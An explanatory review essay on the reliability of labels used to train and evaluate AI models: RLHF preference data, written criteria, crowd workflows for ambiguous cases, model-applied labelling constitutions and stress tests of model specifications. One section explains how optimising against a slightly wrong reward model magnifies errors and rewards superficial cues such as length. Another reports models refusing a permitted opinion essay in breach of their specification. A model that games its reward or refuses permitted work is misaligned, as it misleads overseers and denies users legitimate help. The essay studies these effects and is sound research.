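*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether annotators' answers express preferences at all. It draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, formed opinions on the spot, or understood the same question differently.

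Ghafouri and colleagues' point about abstract criteria is most relevant to vague categories. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Repeat labelling would not reveal these differences, because each annotator's reading is stable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest looking for them by interviewing annotators or testing whether groups respond differently to particular items. They recommend rewriting the question if annotators understand it differently, and consider personalised models only if annotators' values differ.

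This argument rests on survey research and an invented example, not on the paper's own experiments, which measure how often annotators contradict themselves. In PRISM, a dataset of scored chatbot answers, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the researchers found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points out of 100.

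In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so seemingly routine data cleaning can change which prompts count as harmful.

The new verdicts are not necessarily better, because a consistent annotator may be consistently applying the wrong standard. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 also has little room to contradict themselves, which could explain part of the link between consistency and high ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

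### Writing the criterion down

If "helpful" has several meanings, a developer can tell annotators which one to use. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues divide the task into two steps, choosing a context and then comparing the answers in that context. A reward model can go wrong at either step, by applying the wrong standard or by applying the right one badly.

In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attached a written criterion to every comparison in a benchmark covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and labelled which answer was better under each one, or whether the two were equal. The same pair can have different winners under different criteria without contradiction.

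Writing usable criteria was difficult even for one comparison at a time. The team discarded 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, but did not report how many had each fault. It discarded another 15%, about a fifth of the remaining samples, because the annotators could not agree on a winner. Agreement was far from perfect (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.701), even though the team was small and had written its own criteria.

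In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compare agreement on objective and subjective questions. They selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. Language models first marked pairs as objective or subjective and wrote a short guideline for each. Human annotators then verified a smaller set using search engines and language models. The table shows how often other labelling methods agreed with these verified labels.

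| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

Agreement was lower on subjective pairs than on objective pairs for every method. The gap was only five percentage points for people working without language models, but this probably understates how much harder subjective pairs are. The annotators prioritised objective pairs with little controversy and discarded any pair they could not decide, so many of the hardest subjective cases were left out of the test. People working without language models also lacked the expertise for some maths and programming questions, which would have lowered their score on objective pairs.

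As the last row shows, giving the language models precedents, in the form of similar pairs that people had already labelled, raised their agreement with the verified labels on subjective pairs from 77% to 84%. The precedents may have taught them the verifiers' conventions, such as how much detail to expect. That is useful if the conventions match what the developer wants, but agreement with the verified labels can't show whether they do.

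In an earlier version of their dataset, Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked pairs to their starting set and saw almost no improvement. But a model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which was much larger. The checks removed factual errors and wrong labels as well as unclear comparisons, so clearer standards can explain only part of the improvement.

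### How optimisation can magnify an error

A reward model that is slightly wrong can make a chatbot very wrong, because training pushes the chatbot towards whatever scores higher. Developers usually limit this push with a penalty for departing from the chatbot's original behaviour. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original chatbot gives answer y, and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

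$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original chatbot gives the full carpet guide half the time and the short answer half the time, and the guide scores 0.41 higher. With β at 1, training reproduces the annotators' split, and the chatbot gives the guide 60% of the time. It gives the guide 88% of the time with β at 0.2, 98% with β at 0.1, and every time without any penalty.

Whether this is good depends on where the 60% came from. If every annotator was correctly looking for thorough answers and 40% of the choices were slips, optimisation has raised accuracy from 60% in the labels to 98% in the answers. If the developer wanted brief answers, accuracy has fallen from 40% to 2%. Like a majority vote, optimisation can correct scattered mistakes but strengthens a common misreading.

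An error can also grow because the chatbot may produce answers unlike any that annotators compared. Suppose the reward model has learned from modest differences in length that each doubling adds 0.41 to the score. It will then score an answer eight times as long 1.22 points higher and predict that 77% of annotators prefer it. But the 40% who want brief answers would still reject it, and some of the others might find it too long. No label corrects the score because nobody compared such answers.

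Such cues matter most where the definition is unsettled. If annotators agree that a dangerous mistake makes one answer worse, a large difference in scores can outweigh a small bonus for length. If they are divided about two answers, the scores should be close and the bonus may decide the winner. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this in early experiments, where reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues such as text format. Stating the preference behind each pair helped to avoid this. They gave no figures and described the findings as under-studied.

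Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge replies to unclear requests. Replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while replies that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.94. They also examined the 50 prompts that seemed most likely to divide people in WildBench, a benchmark of real requests. In 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the reply that complied. Replies that asked for clarification lost in five of six cases. A chatbot trained to score well with this judge would probably learn to comply and to ask fewer questions, even where many people would prefer otherwise.

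That last step is an inference. Zhang and colleagues and Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models and judges, but they did not train a chatbot against them to see whether its answers got worse. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that optimising harder against unreliable labels only fits a model more closely to measurement error, but they did not measure this effect. The link they report between inconsistency and lower harm ratings is a correlation, and it concerns only the labels.

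A direct test would need two sets of labels for the same pairs of answers, one from annotators given a rule about length and one from annotators without it. Researchers could train a reward model on each set, optimise copies of the same chatbot against each model, and count the answers that break the developer's rule as they lower the penalty β. If optimisation magnifies the effect of the missing rule, the difference between the chatbots should grow larger than the difference between the sets of labels.

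## Trials with people: finding unclear cases and ruling on them

Adding a sentence about public officials to the guideline can settle the Hale message, but someone must first notice that the sentence is needed. Professional teams find such gaps through repeated rounds of labeling and review. *In Search of Ambiguity* describes how trusted annotators at the Linguistic Data Consortium label some of the data, review disagreements and corner cases, agree on rulings, update the guideline and start again. This takes many hours from trained people who can talk to one another. Crowd workers usually have little contact with the requester, who posts the task and pays for the labels, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to find and resolve unclear cases.

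### One labeller whose concept changes

Even a person labelling alone finds items that their idea of the category doesn't settle, and that idea can change as they see more items. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls this change "concept evolution". Someone sorting pages by whether they are about cats may accept the first page about lions but reject the tenth because they have since decided that they meant pets. Unless they relabel the earlier pages, the dataset will contain both rulings.

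*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016), a talk that covers this work, reports that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. They repeated their own label 81.7% of the time on average, so each changed the labels on about 37 pages. The crowd workers in *Consistency is Key* were less consistent, but they were labelling disputed items.

For six of the nine experts, significantly more labels changed in one direction, such as from "yes" to "no", than in the other. With two labels and 37 changes, a split of 25 to 12 would be just uneven enough to be significant. Slips should go in both directions about equally often, so most of these experts had probably moved their boundary between the labels, even though they knew better than most people why consistent labels matter.

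Shankar and colleagues (2024) describe a related effect they call "criteria drift", in which people who write criteria for judging a language model's outputs revise those criteria after seeing the outputs. The team that relabelled ImageNet also revised its class definitions after seeing the data. A requester who finishes the guideline before looking at any data will probably have to rewrite it.

Structured labelling lets people put off a ruling until they have seen more cases. Labellers start with the usual two categories but can create groups inside each, with tags such as "lions" or "cat posters". Once they decide, they can move, merge or split the groups, so they can relabel every page about lions at once. An assisted version also recommends groups and shows similar items.

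People preferred structured labelling to a conventional tool, and with it they revised their labels significantly more often and labelled more consistently. Consistency is a sensible goal when the labeller's own concept is the standard, but it is weaker evidence of good labels when they are working for someone else. For example, a labeller who assumes that insults to ministers are harassment will put the Hale message in the main pile and never make a group for it.

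### Turning disagreements into decisions

When there are several annotators, their disagreements can show which groups to make. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) argue that writing a comprehensive guideline is often too much work, even for a seemingly simple concept. Screening out poor workers does not help when the guideline is at fault, and can lead requesters to reject honest work.

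In one method, crowd workers first label the items. Where they disagree, they write reasons for their labels and then review each other's reasons. This sorts the disputed items into categories, and the requester decides which label each category gets. For harassment, a requester might receive 300 messages under "insults to politicians" and label them all with one decision, which they could later reverse without buying new labels.

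Chang and colleagues tested the method on image labelling. According to *In Search of Ambiguity*, they found that asking workers for reasons, with no further processing, did not make them more accurate. One would expect this if the guideline has a gap, because the requester can use a worker's reason to identify the question the guideline leaves open, but the worker still doesn't know how the requester would answer it.

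Revolt relies on disagreement between workers to find unclear cases. If everyone who sees the Hale message calls it harassment, nobody has to give a reason and the message never reaches the requester.

### Sending workers to look for unclear cases

The workflow tested in *In Search of Ambiguity* starts before any labelling and does not wait for disagreement. It has three stages:

1. **Find.** Workers read the draft instructions, search the web for an image whose label seems unclear under them, and describe the problem in a short tag.
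2. **Resolve.** The requester picks some of these examples and marks each as "yes" or "no".
3. **Label.** The marked examples join the instructions, and workers label the data. If a trial batch is still poor, the requester repeats the earlier stages.

The test of the Find stage used the question "Is there a dog in this image?" Fifteen workers searched independently, and another 15 could see what earlier workers had submitted. Of the independent workers' examples, 60% were plausible and four of the 15 were distinct and useful. Seeing earlier submissions raised these figures to 93% and five of 15.

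In pilots, the instructions for finding ambiguity were unclear, and some workers sent the sort of picture that comes up in a search for "ambiguous image", which had nothing to do with dogs. But one worker sent a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog", and the researchers, who had thought the term meant only a children's toy, learned that it is also a name for small breeds.

The researchers then tested the Label stage with 40 images and three questions. Each question had two versions with different intended meanings, and the wording alone did not make clear which was intended. Nine workers labelled each image. The table shows how often they gave the intended label.

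| Question and intended meaning | No examples | Random examples | Images of unclear cases | Tags for unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: real dogs only | 75.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% | 91.0% |
| Dog: also wolves and foxes | 70.1% | 66.4% | 89.5% | 91.0% |
| Fake dog: animals that look like dogs | 47.8% | 59.0% | 68.5% | 79.0% |
| Fake dog: inanimate objects | 78.7% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 87.0% |
| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1% | 78.7% | 89.2% | 91.0% |
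| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 96.9% |

Averaged over the six versions, accuracy was 72% with no examples, 78% with random examples, 86% with images of unclear cases and 89% with tags. Showing images and tags together did no better than tags alone. A tag such as "robot dog" names a whole class, whereas workers who see one picture have to guess what it is an example of. In the study of surgical instruments, the version with pictures did best, but those annotators had to recognise objects in difficult images rather than learn where a category ends.

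Rulings seemed to help workers with closely similar cases they had not seen, but not much with other cases. In the version that included wolves and foxes, the instructions marked a robot dog as "no" and did not mention stuffed toys. Accuracy on stuffed toys still rose from 22% with no examples to 100% with either images or tags. On a mixed group of other unclear images, accuracy fell from 89% with no examples to 76% with images and 80% with tags.

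A real project would probably gain less, because the researchers acted as the requester and some of the 40 test images came from the Find stage. They already knew the test's unclear cases when they chose the examples.

### When most workers agree on the wrong answer

In the same experiment, the majority of workers sometimes chose the wrong label. When the instructions included random examples, workers gave the intended label to only 42% of the ambiguous images in two versions of the task, one that counted wolves and foxes as dogs and one that asked for animals that look like dogs. They were right on 99% and 87% of the unambiguous images, respectively. The 42% is the accuracy of a majority vote according to the paper's text, but of individual workers according to the table's caption.

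The results for the version with wolves and foxes are clearer when broken down by type of image. Only 15% of labels were right for wolves and foxes, 22% for stuffed toys, 26% for robots and 30% for statues, compared with 58% for cartoons and 59% for dog-shaped objects. A majority vote of nine was therefore probably wrong about the wolves and foxes, toys, robots and statues, and right about the rest.

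Many projects buy only three labels per item. If three independent workers had labelled each stuffed toy, all three would have given the same wrong label about 47% of the time. They would have disagreed on roughly half of the toys, enough for a requester to notice the question and rule on it. But if the requester applied the ruling only to the disputed toys, the other half would keep their unanimous wrong labels. After finding an unclear case, a team therefore has to recheck the items on which everyone agreed.

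### Letting annotators talk

Annotators can also try to settle disagreements themselves. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had crowd workers discuss disputed text classifications in one objective and one subjective task. Discussion could make answers more accurate, but whether a case could be resolved depended on how strongly people had disagreed and why, and on how much and how well they discussed it.

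It makes sense that the reason for a disagreement matters. If one worker has overlooked the word "not", another can point it out and settle the disagreement. But if two workers have filled a gap in the guideline differently, there is no mistake to point out, so they can agree only if one gives way or they invent a rule. Unless someone writes that rule down, the next pair will have to invent their own and may choose the opposite.

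Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used discussion to help decide a much vaguer question, which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. They built Anthropic's *TASTE* benchmark to test whether AI models could judge such proposals, and needed labels that experienced researchers would share. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal independently. They also rated their confidence for each set of three proposals, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores. The finished benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time.

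People who have just talked to each other tend to agree, so a fair test compares researchers who were in different conversations. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other discussion of the same proposals. Chance agreement would be 50%.

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
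| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise overall agreement, counting judgements at all confidence levels. Agreement rose only for strong-confidence judgements, and that nine-point rise could easily be chance, since there were 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. In a breakdown by person, one researcher supplied 30 of the 58 strong-confidence preferences. That researcher's agreement was 62%, compared with 59% for all of their judgements before discussion.

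One result does suggest that discussion may add something that pooling scores does not. When Baig and colleagues averaged the strong-confidence scores from before the discussion with the partner's, agreement was only 57%. They credit the rise from 53% to 68% to discussion and the confidence filter together, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

The 77% also depends on a second filter, which kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. Among strong-confidence judgements after discussion, this second filter raised agreement from 68% to 83% for proposals on the same research question and from 64% to 79% for proposals on different ones. Of 353 comparisons on the same question, 65 passed the confidence filter and 19 passed both. This is a reasonable way to build a test with dependable answers, but it discards unclear cases that a classifier in use will still have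 to label.

The recorded discussions give some idea of what a better rubric could have fixed. A language model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

- In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know of relevant earlier work.
- In 6%, both found the text confusing.
- In 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise.
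- In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.
- In 5%, it was unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question that had prompted it.

The rest had other causes. Discussion should resolve misreadings quickly. The differences in weighting come from the vagueness of "better", and discussion did not always remove them. In one case, one researcher ranked a proposal first because it was a simple, necessary first step, while the other marked it down for lack of novelty. Each understood the other's reason, but both kept their rankings. A line in the rubric about how much novelty counts would have settled the label, though the two might still have disagreed. Baig and colleagues instead recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrower specialities, which would help mainly with the disagreements about facts.

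Discussion also cannot reveal an interpretation that everyone shares. If all four researchers had taken "better" to mean "more novel", they would have had no disagreement to discuss.

### Choosing which items to review

A team with thousands of disputed items can't discuss them all, so it needs some way to rank them. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, propose a score for this. Both work for Quality Match, the annotation company behind the earlier research on ambiguous pedestrians. They define an item's ambiguity as the probability that an annotator calls it unsolvable or, failing that, gives a different answer from a second annotator who also considers it solvable:

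$$\text{amb}=1-\frac{1}{1-q_?}\sum_{k}q_k^2$$

Here q_k is the probability that an annotator chooses label k, and q_? is the probability that they answer "can't solve". If everyone answers "can't solve", the score is 1. An even split between two labels scores 0.5, and an 80/20 split scores 0.32. If 40% answer "yes", 40% answer "no" and 20% answer "can't solve", the score is 0.6.

The score distinguishes some cases that the measure used by Schwirten and colleagues did not. With five possible labels, the older measure gives 0.25 for both an 80/20 and a 70/30 split between two labels. The new score is 0.32 for the 80/20 split and 0.42 for the 70/30 split.

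These figures assume that the team knows the true probabilities, but it may have only five answers per item. Klugmann and Kondermann therefore use Bayesian statistics, which combines a starting assumption with the observed answers to show how plausible each possible score is. If every split between two labels is equally plausible at the start and five annotators divide four to one, the 95% interval for the score runs from about 0.08 (almost clear) to 0.50 (evenly split). With 100 annotators divided 80 to 20, it narrows to about 0.23 to 0.41. A ranking based on five labels per item therefore depends partly on luck, and the team might do better to buy more labels for the items with wide intervals before calling in an expert.

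Unless annotators use the "can't solve" option, a high score doesn't show whether an item needs more context or a new rule. Chen and Zhang note that collecting context for every item in advance is often infeasible, but the score could at least narrow down which items need it. Disagreement between language models is a cheaper signal of the same type, though models often make the same errors.

The formula treats annotators as interchangeable, so a 70/30 split scores 0.42 whether the annotators are guessing or each consistently apply one of two readings. If they all read the item the same way, its estimated score is close to zero and it goes to the bottom of the list.

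### What the methods cost

Of these methods, Find-Resolve-Label has the most predictable cost. Fifteen searches and a few rulings cost the same whether the dataset has a thousand items or a million, although a varied dataset may need several rounds. Structured labelling needs no crowd, but one person has to read every item. Revolt's cost depends on how often workers disagree. If they dispute 10% of 10,000 messages, the requester pays for written reasons and reviews on 1,000.

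Expert discussion takes the most time. For TASTE, four researchers each spent 90 minutes working alone and 60 minutes in discussion on each batch of five research questions. At that rate, the 45 questions took 90 hours of expert time, or about an hour for each of the 92 pairs in the benchmark.

Even among crowd workers, discussion takes longer than plain labelling and may not be the best use of the money. *In Search of Ambiguity* cites an earlier test in which workers justified their answers and then reconsidered them after reading an argument for the other side. Their accuracy generally improved, but spending the same budget on more labels improved it more. More labels help when most errors are slips, but not when most workers share the wrong reading, as they did with the stuffed toys.

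The requester can check for shared misreadings with little work by labeling a random sample of the items on which all the workers agreed, without seeing their answers. If the workers have misread the guideline on 2% of those items, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If they have misread it on 10%, a sample of 30 is enough.

This check works only if the requester has a definite category in mind and knows what else the words could mean. For the dog questions, labelling more stuffed toys might not have shown the researchers that "toy dog" can also mean a small breed such as a Chihuahua.

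## Trials of detailed definitions applied by language models

Each time a team rules on an unclear case, it adds a sentence to the guideline. If the team keeps finding such cases, the guideline becomes too long for annotators to remember. A language model can reread the whole guideline for every message, so researchers have tested whether models can apply definitions of this length.

### What a labelling constitution contains

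*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) uses one long document, called a constitution, for each category. The term comes from "constitutional AI", in which a short list of principles guides a chatbot's behavior, but these documents define labels. The constitution for harassment has ten parts and more than 300 lines.

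| Part | Content for harassment |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Category code, version and related standards |
| Definition | A short statement of what counts |
| Key terms | Three required elements, with inclusions and exclusions |
| Scope | The whole conversation, not single messages |
| Behaviours | Threats, bullying, stalking and others, each defined |
| Conservatism | How readily to flag a doubtful case |
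| Intent and content | Two separate labels |
| Boundaries | Rulings on where neighbouring categories begin |
| Examples | Conversations with labels and reasons |
| Edge cases | A ruling on every disagreement the team has investigated |

A conversation is harassment only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. The message about Minister Hale would probably not meet the third requirement, since it is a single insult with no threat.

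The team wrote the document by merging a public description of the category, a workbook of rulings for human annotators, and the prompt its software already used. These sources contradicted each other on some questions, including whether criticising a public figure's professional performance is harassment. The team had to debate each contradiction and write down a ruling.

The separate labels for intent and content resolve another common ambiguity. With one label, annotators have to guess whether the developer cares about intent or content. A user who asks a chatbot to write a defamatory message about a coworker shows harassing intent even if the chatbot refuses. A user who asks for a summary of a forum thread shows no such intent, but the summary may contain abuse.

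### Disagreement between models as a search tool

Berlin and Swanda look for gaps in a constitution by having models from different vendors use it to label the same conversations. When their labels differ, a software agent traces the disagreement to a section of the constitution and drafts a change to the wording. A person accepts, edits or rejects the draft. The models then label the conversations again, which shows whether the change resolved the disagreement without creating new ones.

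The changes are usually narrow. Under one, a threat quoted in a news report does not count as harassing content. Under another, a user who supplies a threat and asks the chatbot to improve it shows harassing intent.

Revolt, the crowd workflow that turned workers' disagreements into questions for the requester, used the same principle. Models make the search easier, but someone still has to decide what the category should cover. The reviewer also has to catch bad drafts. Berlin and Swanda report that some drafts conflicted with earlier rulings and that the agent still makes suggestions that mislead reviewers.

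### How far six definitions differ

To measure how much the wording matters, Berlin and Swanda had one model, GPT-5.4, label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, under six definitions. Four came from published safety taxonomies, and the other two were Cisco's own paragraph and the full constitution. The comparison also included labels from people who had read the constitution.

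Any two sets of labels differed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech and on 209 to 587 per 1,000 for non-violent crime, with harassment in between.

Most definitions of hate speech can be stated in a sentence because they center on attacks against people with protected characteristics. "Non-violent crime" covers acts as varied as piracy and drug manufacture, and published definitions set its limits differently. Meta's Llama Guard 3 includes making unlicensed firearms, while OpenAI's definition excludes advice that refers to getting a weapon. NVIDIA's AEGIS includes encouraging people to use tobacco or alcohol. Two developers who report how often their chatbots assist with "non-violent crime" may therefore be counting different kinds of conversations.

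Cisco's paragraph also produced substantially different labels from the constitution on harassment and non-violent crime, although the team had derived it from the constitution. A summary evidently loses many of the rulings. These comparisons use the same model and conversations, so the definitions probably explain most of the differences. However, the model labelled each conversation only once under each definition, and some labels would change on a second run.

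### People and models with the same document

Four people labelled the HarmBench conversations using the full constitution. Berlin and Swanda compared three of these people with three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and counted how often each group of three was not unanimous about intent.

| Category | Three people, splits per 1,000 | Three models, splits per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
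| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The only large gap is for non-violent crime, where the human trio split on about 118 of the 392 conversations and the models on 33. Much of that gap may come from disagreement over piracy, which the constitution lists as a crime. One of the paper's examples, which represents 100 similar cases, is a request to download a copyrighted film for free, and only one of the four annotators flagged it. If that annotator was in the trio and the similar cases were labeled the same way, piracy accounts for about 100 of the 118 splits. One reminder that piracy counts as a crime might then have removed most of the gap.

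The piracy cases still support the claim that people do not reliably follow a long document. The rule was explicit, but three of the four annotators did not apply it, so a majority vote would have given the wrong label.

Berlin and Swanda also examined all 91 cases in which most human annotators disagreed with most models about intent. They found that the annotators made two recurring mistakes. Annotators often chose one category for a conversation that belonged in two, for example financial harm but not non-violent crime. They also flagged alarming language, such as death threats with no identifiable target, without checking the required elements.

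The first mistake may be partly due to the working conditions, since annotators had to consider every category in the taxonomy while the models judged one category at a time. A fairer test would also have annotators judge one category at a time.

### What the 57-fold reduction measures

HarmBench contains few ordinary conversations, so Berlin and Swanda also used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each category they took 200 conversations that Cisco's system had flagged as suspicious and 1,000 that it had classified as harmless. Six models each labelled every conversation once with the paragraph and once with the constitution. The team had not used either dataset to refine the constitutions.

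The table shows how often five of the models disagreed with the sixth, Claude Opus 4.6, about intent, per 1,000 conversations.

| Model | Harassment, paragraph | Harassment, constitution | Hate speech, paragraph | Hate speech, constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 2.2 |
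| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The largest reduction is 57-fold, for GPT-5.4 Mini on harassment. The smallest in the full results is from 2.5 to 1.7, for Gemini on hateful content.

The 57-fold figure mostly concerns conversations that initially looked harmless. For harassment, suspicious conversations make up 0.88% of real traffic, so Berlin and Swanda weighted the 200 suspicious ones to count for 8.8 in every 1,000. A dispute over one of them therefore adds 0.044 to the rate per 1,000, compared with about 1 for a dispute over a presumed harmless conversation.

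With the paragraph, GPT-5.4 Mini and Opus disagreed on 22.9 per 1,000 conversations. At most 8.8 of these can have been suspicious conversations, so at least 14 were presumed harmless. With the constitution, the rate was 0.4 per 1,000, which is too low to include even one dispute over a presumed harmless conversation and corresponds to about 9 disputes among the 200 suspicious ones. Gemini's rate of 0.7 corresponds to about 16 disputes, or 8% of the suspicious conversations.

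The constitution therefore nearly eliminated disputes over ordinary traffic. It did so by excluding fiction with no real target and insults aimed at the chatbot, both of which models had flagged under the paragraph. This is valuable to a company whose customers switch off a filter that blocks too much. But the models still disagreed about a noticeable share of the suspicious conversations, the ones a vague definition leaves in doubt.

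Narrowing a category also raises raw agreement by itself. In the extreme case, a constitution that excluded every conversation would produce no disagreement. Berlin and Swanda report as few as 16 positive cases of harassment under the constitution, but they do not report kappa, which would correct for the effect of narrowing.

### Models can agree on the wrong label

Agreement between models is evidence of reliability, not validity, and the ten model judges described earlier shared errors even across model families.

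A clear rule can cause an error that comparing models would not reveal. Version 1.0 of the harassment constitution excluded political criticism of public figures, and it missed 65% of the harassment cases on HarmBench. Of the 26 missed conversations, 17 were requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians. All four human annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Models that applied the exclusion faithfully would all have missed the requests about politicians, so their labels would have agreed.

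Version 1.5 still missed 48%, although its F1 score had risen from 0.47 to 0.65. It is hard to judge how bad this is, because Berlin and Swanda treat human labels in two ways. They used the labels to find a fault in the constitution when version 1.0 missed the defamatory requests, but used the constitution to find fault with the annotators who flagged political criticism in the comparison with models. Both conclusions may be right, but using the second as evidence that the models label more accurately is circular, because the constitution is the standard.

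Berlin and Swanda work for Cisco, which sells systems that detect harmful conversations, so the company has an interest in showing that models can replace annotators. Berlin and Swanda have not released the constitutions because the documents contain harmful examples. Outsiders can write their own constitutions in the same format but can't check these rulings.

The disagreements that remained under the constitution are perhaps the most informative result. The three strongest models had 191 of them on WildChat. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample by hand and judged most to be ambiguous cases rather than failures to follow instructions. Typically, each model cited a different provision of the constitution. More than 30 cases involved role-play about real people, and more than 20 involved a conflict between a rule on slurs and an exclusion for education.

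Many of these disagreements depended on how readily a model inferred bad intent from the user's request. One user asked how to build a botnet, a network of remotely controlled computers, on their own machines "for learning", and how to make it as hard to detect as possible. Opus accepted the educational purpose, while the other five models classified the request as attempted cybercrime. The constitution allows a "plausible lawful purpose", but that phrase does not specify how much benefit of the doubt to give.

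The conservatism setting, which was meant to resolve disagreement between models, is itself open to interpretation. For harassment, models are supposed to flag a conversation only when all the elements are "unambiguously" present, but they differ on what is unambiguous, just as annotators differ on what is abusive. Hart predicted this problem for rules about how to interpret rules. Worked examples might bring the models' thresholds closer together, but Berlin and Swanda leave that question to future work and did not test which parts of a constitution do most to improve agreement.

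### Specifications whose rules conflict

A model specification covers everything a chatbot should do, rather than a single label such as harassment, so its rules can conflict as well as leave gaps. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for both problems in OpenAI's published specification.

They started from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and had models write requests that set two values against each other. One request was for a paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 such requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the scores measured disagreement among the twelve.

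Three judge models then read the specification and decided whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. All five answers failed on 0.7% of the requests where the five models disagreed least and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues argue that if five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that complies. For example, when a question could serve either research or harm, answering may break a safety rule and refusing may break the rule to "assume best intentions".

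The correlation does not prove that the specification is at fault in each case. Requests on which models disagree may be harder, and five models from one company may share weaknesses. The verdicts are also uncertain, because the judges often disagreed (kappa = 0.42). Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1% of 5,000 answers, o3 in 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5%.

In one dispute, a parent had asked a chatbot for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one. o3 rated the response compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude rated it a violation of the rule on factual accuracy because it left out well-established theories. The specification did not settle whether an omission can be inaccurate, but adding a sentence could resolve this. Zhang and colleagues checked the disputes and attribute most of them to differing interpretations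 like these rather than to oversights.

Zhang and colleagues also found a case they would have missed if they had examined only requests on which the models differed. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider these refusals a breach of the specification, which tells models to present views from any part of the spectrum of opinion. Their judgment is debatable, because the specification also tells models to be accurate.

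### Methods from the interpretation of statutes

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) adapts two remedies that legal systems use for unclear wording: agreed methods of interpretation and amendments to the text.

The researchers first measured how often models disagree without either remedy. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and had five models judge whether chatbot answers from WildChat complied with them. On 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. On two of these, including a rule that the answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85%.

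The first remedy is to instruct every model to use the same method of interpretation. Two of the methods are a narrow reading, which keeps to the words of a rule, and a broad reading, which follows its purpose. A narrow reading of "an individual" in the harassment rule would include Minister Hale, whereas a broad reading would include Hale only if the rule exists to protect ministers from ridicule. The other ten methods came from legal canons, the conventions judges use to interpret statutes.

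He and colleagues tested the methods on the five most disputed rules. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models received no method. But a method that helped with one rule did not always help with another, so a developer would have to choose and test a method for each rule.

The second remedy rewrites the rule. He and colleagues had one model apply each rule in 12 ways, once for each method, and measured disagreement by the entropy of its answers:

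$$D=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Here p(y) is the share of the 12 interpretations that give answer y. With two possible answers, D is 0 if all 12 give the same answer, about 0.41 if one differs, and 1 if they split evenly. Another model suggested new wordings, and the researchers kept those that reduced entropy.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and other cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
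| Respect everyone's privacy and other rights | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |

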